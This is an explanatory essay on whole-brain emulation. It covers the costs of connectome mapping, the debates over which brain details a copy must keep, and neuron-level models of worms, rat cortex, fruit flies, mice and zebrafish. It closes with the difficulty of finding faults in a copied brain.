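Tracing neurons has become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first complete connectome, of a worm, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons are bigger and more branched, and Schons puts the cost of checking the tracing in rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the total cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

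Schons expects automation to do much of this. Google Research's tracing software, PATHFINDER, cuts human checking about eightyfold. Researchers can also swell brain tissue with a polymer until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart. If checking becomes nearly automatic, Schons thinks a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Scaling up by a factor of 1,000 gives about $100 billion for a first human connectome.

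He also guesses that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. The two estimates are compatible only if prices keep falling, since the $100 billion assumes today's costs for microscopes and storage. He says the emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will shorten the wait dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

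Recording the brain's activity is further off. Optical methods can record about a million cells 20 times a second. Schons calculates that sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times as many as those methods produce. He expects whole-brain recordings of single cells in mammals to stay infeasible in the near term. Without them, modellers would have to infer activity from the brain's structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

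These obstacles weaken Hanson's argument. A worm has only about 300 neurons, and a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple ones, yet there is still no great model of a worm's nervous system. Schons attributes this to a lack of data for setting each neuron's parameters. Cells may well be simpler than brains, as Hanson says, but a simple model of a cell doesn't help much if nobody can measure its parameters.

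### Can copiers tell which details matter?

The writer Timothy Lee, whom Hanson quotes at length in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, another Overcoming Bias post, rejected emulation for a different reason. Lee argued that one computer can emulate another because people designed the original from a specification that lists which details matter, so a programmer can ignore the rest. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so whoever models it must guess what to leave out. Lee expected the small errors in each model neuron to grow, as small errors in a weather model eventually ruin the forecast.

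Hanson replied that brains evolved to process signals. Any device that processes signals must keep a reliable relation between its inputs and outputs, so it has to insulate its signals from most of its own physical detail, such as changes in temperature or chemistry. Someone copying a brain therefore needs only to find the signals and reproduce how each part transforms them. The weather doesn't process signals, so nothing in it protects large patterns from small disturbances.

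As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who already had artificial ears, none of which fully simulates the physics of a real ear. He added that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to communicate. He was interested in replacing workers, so a copy that worked only as well as a mildly drugged brain would be good enough for his purpose.

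Lee thought Hanson had changed his claim, because finding the brain's key signals sounded like understanding how the brain works, which emulators had said they could avoid. He also noted that biologists knew a great deal about proteins but still couldn't compute how they fold. Hanson answered that emulators need only a decent signal-processing model of each cell type, and that proteins, like the weather, did not evolve to process signals.

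Lee's protein example is weaker than it was, because since 2020 AI systems have predicted the folded shapes of a great many proteins. But those systems learned from well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had already measured, and neuroscientists have no comparable collection for neurons. Hanson's example of artificial ears is weaker than it looks, because their designers understood what an ear is for and the wearer's brain spends months learning to interpret the new signals. If every part of the brain were replaced with a slightly wrong copy, there would be no healthy brain left to adjust.

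The effects of drugs are evidence for both sides. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, observes that drugs can put people to sleep, calm them or make them hallucinate, probably without altering a single connection. A connectome therefore leaves out something important, because it doesn't record serotonin, dopamine and the many other neuromodulators, chemicals that can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit. Hanson argues that a brain tolerates moderate errors in these chemicals, but that doesn't mean a copy can omit them.

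Mandelbaum's objection is strongest against people who expect the connectome alone to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom already include the state of neuromodulation at level 5 and neurotransmitter concentrations at level 6. But a level 6 copy needs ten million times the computing power of a level 4 copy, and far more measurements.

He also suspects that a copy without feelings would have no desires, and so would never act on its own. This seems less of a problem for achieving AGI this way. If the copy's cells send the same signals as the donor's would, including those to its muscles, the copy will get up and start work whether or not it feels anything.

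Koene, the emulation researcher, believes that copiers should use measurement to work out what matters. In his MIRI interview, he proposes choosing a piece of brain and the incoming and outgoing signals of interest, then finding a function that turns the incoming signals into the outgoing ones. Engineers call this system identification. His example is Ted Berger's experimental replacement for part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, which uses a mathematical formula to turn incoming patterns of spikes into outgoing ones. Koene suggests that understanding a part may mean no more than having a good model of it. By that standard, even someone copying a brain neuron by neuron would have to understand every part of it.

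Koene's "hunch" is that spike timing will often be enough, with more detailed data needed in some places, for example to distinguish types of receptor. He thinks mapping every protein in a brain is less likely to be necessary. Like Hanson, he sees signs that the brain has ways to make its signals reliable, such as sending spikes in bursts and using many neurons for the same job.

However, Zanichelli and colleagues report that system identification often can't determine a model's parameters from passive recordings, because more than one set of values fits the data. Two models that match all the recorded activity in a piece of brain may predict different responses to a new situation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to switch neurons on and off as well as record their activity.

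### Is emulation impossible in principle?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further than Lee in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that AGI is impossible. According to Rapaport's (2023) summary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they hold that the brain is a complex system and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do, and they claim that mathematics can't provide one for a complex system.

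Landgrebe and Smith say that a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and that modellers lose information when they average over time or space. They say even an approximate model must fail, because its results will diverge exponentially from reality.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, replies that this shows at most that nobody can model such systems with the mathematics now known. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and their proof covers even methods nobody has invented yet. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof, and rely partly on the opinion of eminent physicists that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't happen. Rapaport also asks why an AGI would need a perfect model when people get by with imperfect ones.

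His answer supports the case for AGI more than the case for emulation, since he doesn't think AI researchers need to emulate the brain. Supporters of emulation can reply that exponential drift only stops them from predicting what one particular brain will do from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, but they only ask an emulation to behave as the original *might* have behaved, given the same noise. An AGI copied from a brain doesn't need to have the same thoughts as its donor, just as a weather model can produce a realistic storm in the wrong county. This reply works only if the errors leave the copy within the normal range of brain activity, because a copy tipped into something like a seizure wouldn't be thinking at all.

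Loosemore claims that nobody can derive a mind's behaviour from the rules of its parts. This is less of an obstacle to copying a brain neuron by neuron than to copying its cognitive design, because an emulator runs the parts and nobody has to derive the behaviour beforehand.

### Copying detail instead of understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a trade-off between understanding and computing power. Near the top of their table, programmers need little data and modest computers, but they have to know what each region of the brain computes. Near the bottom, basic physics supplies most of the rules, but the copier needs a huge number of simple facts, such as the type and position of every molecule. Mandelbaum says that copiers must know *more* as they go down, but he is counting facts about the brain, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom are talking about theory.

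Copying a brain without understanding it, by simulating every detail down to single molecules, would take 10⁴³ operations a second, 10²⁵ times as many as a spiking network needs. No existing scanner could collect the data. A less detailed simulation requires some understanding of the brain. Replacing molecules with concentrations is safe only if the positions of individual molecules make no difference, and replacing a synapse's chemistry with a simple rule is safe only if the rule captures everything the synapse does for the circuit.

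Sandberg and Bostrom therefore think the first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can omit. They suggest making a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues also want to start with detail, studying worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough for researchers to measure structure, activity and molecules in the same animal.

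## What have neuron-level copies of animal nervous systems achieved?

No copy of an animal's nervous system has yet reproduced the animal's normal range of behaviour. The best copies reproduce some reflexes and signalling pathways of the fruit fly. Every project has also had to fill gaps in its map of the nervous system with guesses, training or hand-written rules, so the results depend on more than the wiring.

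### The roundworm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after tracing the cells by hand through thousands of electron microscope images. For decades no other animal had a connectome, so the worm's nervous system was the obvious one to try copying first.

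OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, including its muscles and the fluid around it. It produced a detailed physical body and software for simulating the neurons, but in early demonstrations of crawling, programmers rather than the simulated neurons set the rhythm of the muscles. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, a project member, used the connectome to control a Lego robot, which stopped when the sonar that stood in for the worm's nose detected a nearby obstacle. He had to choose which sensor stood for which neurons and how much input made a neuron fire.

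In 2024, a team in Beijing went further by modelling 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail and connecting them to a simulated body in fluid. The simulated worm zigzagged towards food. The team had adjusted the strengths of the connections until the correlations between the model neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms. The model doesn't cover mating, egg-laying or learning.

The worm's wiring has been mapped for forty years, but nobody has built a complete working model of the animal. One reason is that most of its neurons respond by degrees instead of firing all-or-nothing spikes, and a modeller needs to know how each one responds. Another is that synapses don't carry every signal. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others. Activity spread differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release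 chemicals that act outside synapses.

Recording from a worm's neurons is also surprisingly hard. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of the neurons when the worm is immobilised and less than a third when it can move freely. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

### A piece of rat cortex

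The Blue Brain Project modelled each cell in far more detail but had no connectome to work from. In October 2015 Henry Markram's team published a reconstruction of a block of cortex from young rats, in the region that handles touch. The 0.29-cubic-millimetre block contains about 31,000 neurons, joined by 8 million connections with 37 million synapses in total. Each model neuron has a branching shape and its own ion channels, which puts the model at level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The team distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape, and 207 by both shape and electrical behaviour.

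The team measured cells in slices from many animals, then filled the block with copies of about a thousand reconstructed neurons, so the model was not a copy of any particular rat's cortex. Software placed synapses where branches came close together, then removed some until the numbers matched biological averages. The mouse tracing study of the same year had already undermined the practice of placing synapses by proximity.

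The team fitted the individual cells to recordings but did not tune the whole circuit to produce the activity it was looking for. When the team changed the simulated calcium level around the cells, the circuit switched sharply between synchronised bursts and irregular firing. The model also reproduced several findings from experiments on slices and living animals. But it had no whiskers, body or task, and its synapses didn't change with experience, so it couldn't learn. Its lifelike activity therefore doesn't show that it could do what the real tissue does in an animal.

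### The fly brain model of 2024

The adult fruit fly has offered a much better test, because biologists know what many of its individual neurons do and can switch them on or off in living flies. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two models, from 2019 and 2022, that were built before a complete map of the fly's connections existed. They covered about 14% to 15% of the fly's neurons, and the modellers estimated many of the connections from how close the cells were to each other. One model used very simple neurons and the other used biophysically detailed ones, but neither predicted the activity of specific cells well.

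By 2024 researchers had a nearly complete connectome of the adult brain, called FlyWire. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working model of 127,400 neurons. They used a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires if the total gets high enough. Two equations describe it:

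T dv/dt = g − (v − V₀)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input the neuron is receiving. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike takes effect in the receiving neurons after 1.8 milliseconds. For each synapse between the two cells, it adds 0.275 millivolts to the receiving neuron's g, or subtracts the same amount if the sender is inhibitory.

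The equations imply that a sudden jump in g raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump. A neuron at rest needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single volley triggers it only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. Weaker inputs can still add up if they arrive close together.

All the neurons have the same electrical properties and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. To determine which neurons excite and which inhibit, Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. They took the remaining values from earlier fly research, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at roughly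 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

The model has no body, and its neurons don't fire until stimulated. In a typical experiment, the researchers made chosen sensory neurons fire at random, on average 10 to 200 times a second, and recorded which other neurons responded. Making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths.

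They then compared the model with flies. Earlier work had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. The model also led to discoveries, including one about a class of taste neurons called Ir94e. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they inhibited MN9. The researchers bred flies whose Ir94e neurons could be activated by red light, and found that the light made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. It didn't stop them responding to strong sugar, which the model had also predicted.

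A second set of tests concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated this neuron, and recordings from flies showed the same result. Someone reading only the wiring diagram might have expected both groups to activate it. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons hold back the second group, though the researchers had not yet tested this in flies.

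### What does the 91% count?

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions from their fly model against experiments and found 91% consistent. Most were about whether a given neuron would respond, whether activating it would trigger a movement, or whether silencing it would prevent one. The 91% figure doesn't measure how much of the fly's behaviour the model reproduces or how closely its firing rates match, and the researchers warn that the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

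Of the 164 predictions, 106 came from one screen, in which Shiu and colleagues activated different cell types with light and watched for proboscis extension. The model predicted that 11 types would cause it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and four of those did, so it was right about 101 types. But predicting no extension every time would have been right about 92, because so few cell types cause it. On the remaining predictions, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84%, which is probably the fairer figure and still a good result for a model with one fitted number.

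The result doesn't depend on the exact value of that number. When the researchers raised or lowered it by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88% and 85%, respectively. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. Treating it as excitatory removed the inhibition by bitter taste and Ir94e neurons, and raised the screen's false-alarm rate from 1% to 16%. A copy with every connection right but the wrong sign for one transmitter would therefore lose some of the behaviour.

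Some of the model's failures occur because its neurons start out silent. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly because Phantom inhibits another neuron that normally inhibits the motor pathway. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can travel far beyond a synapse. It failed on a cell type called Usnea, which apparently needs them.

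### Fixing the wiring and learning the rest

Other modellers use training to find values that a connectome doesn't contain. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of the fly's visual motion system with 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. They used connectome data to set which cells connect and by how many synapses. They set the other 734 parameters, including the time constants of the cell types and the strengths of connections between pairs of types, by training the network to detect motion in videos. The training used no recordings from flies. Afterwards, many of the network's cells responded to moving images much as the corresponding cells had in experiments on real flies.

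This is a neural-level model, but building it also required knowing what the circuit does. Before training could start, somebody had to decide that the circuit's job was to detect motion, which Marr would have called part of its computational theory. Biologists knew this from decades of studying fly motion vision. Nobody could write down an equally precise task for the human frontal lobe, and someone who could specify tasks for all of human thought might be able to train an ordinary neural network on them without using the connectome.

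*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome of the entire fly brain as the structure of a network that learns to move a simulated body. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. A network like this can show that fly wiring is a usable starting point for learning. To show that the wiring produces the walking, it would also have to do better than networks with other wiring.

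### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes him calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors." The article also says the 2024 model was 95% accurate. That figure matches the result from the screen of 106 cell types, which tested one movement.

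A few days later, Eon Systems' engineers gave a more modest description in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), saying that they had combined existing parts. The brain is the model by Shiu, who works at Eon, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's anatomy with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model, reads a few of the brain's output neurons, and sends commands back to the body.

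The connectome supplies much of the feeding behavior. When the body touches sugar, taste neurons activate, and the signal travels through the mapped wiring to MN9, as it did in the 2024 model without a body. In grooming, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the wiring carries the signal to output neurons that trigger cleaning. A separate controller then moves the legs.

The connectome contributes much less to walking. Activity in one type of neuron sets the forward speed, and activity in two other types sets the direction, but controllers trained to imitate real flies control how the six legs move. The brain connectome could hardly have done this, because it doesn't include the nerve cord, where most of a fly's leg circuits are. Eon's engineers compare their method to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

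The engineers also chose by hand how strongly each sensation drives its neurons and how far each output neuron changes the body's movement. They added a model of the fly's visual system, but call its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The simulated brain has no hunger and doesn't learn. The engineers write that the results don't prove structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

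*Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, a promotional page in Eon Systems' name but hosted outside its main website, is much bolder. It claims that the simulated fly navigates, grooms, walks and feeds with "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." The engineers' own account contradicts both claims, since they chose the links between brain and body by hand and used trained controllers for the legs.

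Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a realistic walk can prove little about the connectome behind it. Her team linked the connectome of the roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They fed signals about the body's position into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The combination, which the team called a "digital sphinx", walked very much like a fly.

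In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might produce walking if it were connected to the body the way Eon's model is. He adds that Eon hasn't published enough detail to tell whether its model is more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agrees, calling it "not a full blown copy of a fly". By both accounts the leg movements came from training, but the article says Eon used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation.

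The obvious control would be to shuffle the connectome and run the same simulated fly again. If it still walked to the food and ate, the wiring would not explain the behaviour. Shuffling would probably disrupt the feeding and grooming pathways, since it stopped the sugar response in the 2024 model. But the coordinated steps that look so lifelike in the video would probably remain.

### Adding the nerve cord

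Two newer maps let researchers connect a fly's brain to a body with fewer shortcuts because they include the nerve cord. This is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and contains the motor neurons for its legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* introduced BANC, the first densely reconstructed map to join an adult fly's brain and nerve cord. BANC comes from a female, and the second map, MaleCNS, comes from a male.

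MaleCNS prompted many online demonstrations in the late summer of 2026, including fly brains that supposedly played computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it was overtrained on one song and didn't work on others. Other people had trained controllers on top of the connectome that were so flexible that Mineault considered the connectome irrelevant.

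Two preprints tested the new maps much more carefully. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran BANC as a network of 172,433 neurons with the 2024 model's parameters unchanged. They first stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. To pass, a pathway had to meet criteria they had written down beforehand, and fail to meet them when they shuffled the wiring. Seven passed, including pathways for tasting sugar and reacting to a looming object.

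Most of the successful pathways supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input, and the failures often had a clear cause. For example, a real fly escapes when a large neuron called the giant fibre makes a jump muscle contract. In the model, the signal stopped at the motor neuron because the giant fibre reaches it largely through electrical junctions, which the connectome doesn't include. When the researchers added a strong enough connection by hand, the motor neuron fired every time the giant fibre did.

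The network also responded unrealistically to smells. In a real fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons involved in learning about odours. In the model, it activated 68%, and 67% kept firing without any odour once something had started them. The researchers had to weaken one class of synapse to about 15% of its original strength to bring the response down to a realistic level.

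They then put the network into NeuroMechFly and let 20 simulated flies look for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached only 18%. This seems to be the control that Eon's demonstration lacked.

But the network's wiring determined only whether the fly found the odour attractive. A hand-written rule, one of two linking the network to the body, steered the fly. It compared the odour on the fly's left and right, and turned the fly by an amount that depended on "valence", the network's single number for how attractive the odour was. The rewired network produced a low valence, so its fly barely turned. When the researchers held the valence at a suitable value in an arena with three odour sources, flies with the rewired network reached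 an average of 2.55 of them. Flies whose odour-learning centre the researchers had removed reached all three.

The learning result has a similar weakness. The researchers paired an odour with a signal that weakened certain Kenyon cell synapses, and afterwards none of the 20 flies approached the odour. But the flies avoided it just as much if the signal had come without the odour, because the Kenyon cells were firing anyway. The network learned a real association only after the researchers weakened the overactive class of synapses. This still goes beyond the 2024 model, which had no way to learn.

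In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the odour experiment and also traced its success to the hand-written rule. He then ran both maps in simulated bodies and labelled every part he had engineered. Without engineered help for this behaviour, both networks extended the proboscis in response to sugar in all five runs. When he pushed a leg joint, the network activated muscles that resisted the push. This reflex persisted in nearly every test in which he replaced the simulated muscles with motors or other mechanisms.

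Neither network could keep the fly's body standing. The body stayed 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres high, the same as when it was limp, whereas playing back a real fly's posture held it at 1.1 to 1.5 millimetres. The front legs often alternated correctly, but the six legs never coordinated, and the fly tipped over. Spikes from the motor neurons could power the wings, but the fly needed a trained controller to stay stable in the air. With all the senses switched on, the foraging fly didn't turn towards an odour, and sugar under its feet never activated MN9.

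The shuffling tests in this work also suggest that some behaviors need a more detailed copy than others. Feeding still worked when Muñoz Arias swapped connections between neurons of the same type, so the exact partners didn't matter, but it failed when he shuffled the synapse counts. In most tests, the leg reflex also depended on the exact partners. Even if averages over each cell type were enough to copy feeding, they would therefore not be enough for the leg reflex.

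Both papers are preprints, and modeling the muscles better or adding the missing electrical junctions might change some of the results. But both show that wiring taken directly from a map can produce specific responses with very little fitting. They also show that anyone simulating a whole fly still has to supply much of its coordination.

### Mouse and zebrafish data

Research on mice has produced excellent data but no comparable copy. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a combined record of activity and wiring from one mouse's visual cortex. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and roughly 500 million synapses. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, the sort of link between structure and function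 that an emulator needs.

The same group of papers described a neural network trained on recordings from several mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving dots. It learned to do this without copying the synapses, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Models that represent individual cortical neurons cover only parts of the mouse brain. Schons's example is a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex, while the whole brain has some 70 million.

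The larval zebrafish is small and transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain at once. In 2025 a team from Google, Harvard and the Janelia research campus released ZAPBench, which uses recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one fish to test how well programs can predict each neuron's activity up to about 30 seconds ahead. The programs learn from past activity and don't use a map of the synapses, so accurate predictions don't show that anyone has copied the circuit. The team is also mapping the same fish's connectome, which should eventually let researchers test whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

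The table puts these projects side by side. The last two rows describe models that predict recorded activity without copying the wiring.

| Animal and model | Neurons | What people fitted or supplied | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 2024 | 136 of 302 | Connection strengths, fitted to recordings | Zigzag movement towards food |
| Rat cortex, 2015 | About 31,000 | Cell properties fitted to recordings; wiring estimated from cell shapes | Lifelike activity, no behaviour |
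| Fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | One number for synaptic strength | Feeding and grooming signals, no body |
| Fly motion vision, 2024 | Tens of thousands | 734 numbers, learned by training on a motion task | Realistic responses to moving images |
| Eon's embodied fly, 2026 | About 140,000 | Trained leg controllers and hand-chosen links to the body | Walking, grooming and feeding |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, odour test, 2026 | 172,433 | Two hand-written rules and the body model's gait | Odour-seeking and learned avoidance |
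| Fly brain and nerve cord, muscle test, 2026 | 155,858 (female) and 166,700 (male) | Synaptic strength, a few network edits, and controllers for walking and stable flight | Feeding and leg reflexes; no standing or six-leg walking without a controller |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | About 75,000 recorded | A network trained on recordings | Predicted responses to new images |
| Larval zebrafish, 2025 | About 70,000 recorded | Programs trained on past activity | Short-term predictions of brain activity |

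## What happens when a neuron-level copy does not work?

When the simulated flies fell over, the researchers could tell that something was wrong with the legs because they knew how a fly stands. The builders of a blind copy of a human brain would know only that the whole copy should behave like a person. If its neurons stayed silent or all fired together as in a seizure, or if the copy flailed and talked nonsense, the builders could see that it had failed, but they would not know what most of its parts should be doing.

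An exact copy would work whether or not anyone understood it, so a lack of understanding matters only if the first attempt contains mistakes. It almost certainly would, because every project so far has involved guesses and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

### Different faults, the same symptoms

At least five kinds of fault could spoil a copy. The table gives one way in which each of them might produce each symptom.

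| Fault | Silence | Seizure-like activity | Incoherent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the scan | Excitatory connections are missing | Inhibitory connections are missing | Signals go to the wrong cells |
| Wrong models of cells | Neurons need too much input to fire | Neurons need too little input to fire | Neurons fire at the wrong moments |
| Missing neuromodulators or glia | Cells lack a chemical that keeps them active | Cells lack a chemical that calms them | Circuits stay in the wrong mode, such as sleep |
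| Wrong starting state | Too few neurons are active to keep activity going | Too many neurons start close to firing | Different regions start out of step |
| No suitable body | No sensory signals arrive | Movements produce no feedback to restrain them | Sensations don't match movements |

Builders looking at a silent copy therefore couldn't tell which row to investigate. The copy could also have several faults at once. If one error makes a circuit too excitable and another inhibits it too much, the two may roughly cancel out, and repairing only one makes the copy behave worse. Someone judging the repair by the copy's behaviour would then undo it, even though it was correct.

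*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation based on a connectome as a twin of the wiring, run in a single state with assumed rules for how the cells behave. If the simulation fails because modellers got one of these rules wrong, or left out a chemical that acts on the whole brain, they cannot trace the failure to a single neuron.

Even supporters of uploading expect trouble of this sort. In the 2023 online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher known as davidad defended a plan to upload a human before 2040. He put the chance that membrane proteins in neurons would be a serious obstacle at about 70%, and the chance that glia would be one at about 30%. The membrane proteins turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he thought a scan would have to measure dozens of very different kinds.

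### How long would it take to find one fault?

If only one neuron were faulty, the builders might find it quickly. Suppose they have a correct recording of every neuron in the original brain. They simulate half of the copy's neurons and play back recordings in place of the rest, so that the simulated half receives the right signals. If the simulated neurons' activity matches their recordings, the fault is in the other half. The builders then split the faulty half in two and test again.

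Seventeen such tests can pick out one neuron among 2¹⁷, or 131,072. The fly connectome has 139,255 neurons, so it needs at most 18 tests. The human brain has 86 billion neurons but needs at most 37 tests, only 19 more than the fly's, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. With recordings this complete, software could even feed every neuron its recorded inputs and check all the outputs in a single run.

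But this assumes there is only one fault. If 1% of neurons are wrong, the fly has about 1,400 faulty neurons and the human brain 860 million. At 18 and 37 tests each, finding them all would take up to 25,000 tests for the fly and 32 billion for the human. The first tests would also be useless, because a random group of 1,000 neurons has only about one chance in 23,000 of containing no fault. Both halves would usually fail until the groups were down to about 70 neurons.

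The recordings don't exist either. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. A probe that picks up a hundred neurons in a human brain records only one in 860 million. Without recordings, the builders don't know what signals half a brain should receive from the other half, so they can't test either half on its own. They have to run the whole copy and judge its behaviour, and if many neurons are wrong, fixing one will probably make no visible difference.

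A recording must also include a situation in which the fault matters. The miswired calculator got 83 of the 100 single-digit sums right, so a recording of it doing only those 83 would have shown nothing wrong. Similarly, recordings of someone lying still and looking at pictures might not reveal a fault that affects planning a journey.

Real neurons don't respond identically each time, which makes each comparison uncertain. If a test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, all 37 tests in a series will be right only about 15% of the time. The builders could deal with this with fairly little extra work by repeating each test.

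A fault outside the neurons is harder to deal with. If the copy lacks a chemical that influences the whole brain, every half and every quarter of it fails, so the builders learn that something general is wrong but not what it is. One participant in the moonshot discussion said researchers would probably check the simulator for mistakes, then the scan, then the biological measurements, before suspecting that they had failed to measure a whole category of information. The participant thought that AI assistants could speed up the checks, but that working out what was missing would need a deep understanding of the field.

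The same participant worried about "endless parameter-fiddling". A wrong model can fit the available data very well if it has enough adjustable parameters, and the better it fits, the less reason anyone has to look for the mistake.

### One lobster rhythm from many circuits

Faults are even harder to recognise because of degeneracy, which means that different sets of cell and synapse properties can produce the same behaviour in a circuit. The best-known demonstration is *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), about a small group of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of cell in this group fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm.

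The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers, joined by seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to almost complete control of the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits (5⁶ × 6⁴).

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then compared the timing of the bursts with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, were within the normal range on all 15 measures. These included all 150 possible combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any of the tested strengths, but the synapse from the first follower to the second was almost always weak.

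The failures also matter for debugging, because the symptom doesn't reveal whether the neurons or the synapses are at fault. Prinz and colleagues show one set of examples in which they changed only the synapses and another in which they changed only the neurons. Both sets include a circuit in which one follower fires constantly while the other two cells are silent, and a circuit in which the followers fire in the wrong order. The balance of fast and slow synapses could explain the wrong order in these examples, but the researchers found no obvious explanation for many other circuits, although each had only three neurons and they knew every number in it.

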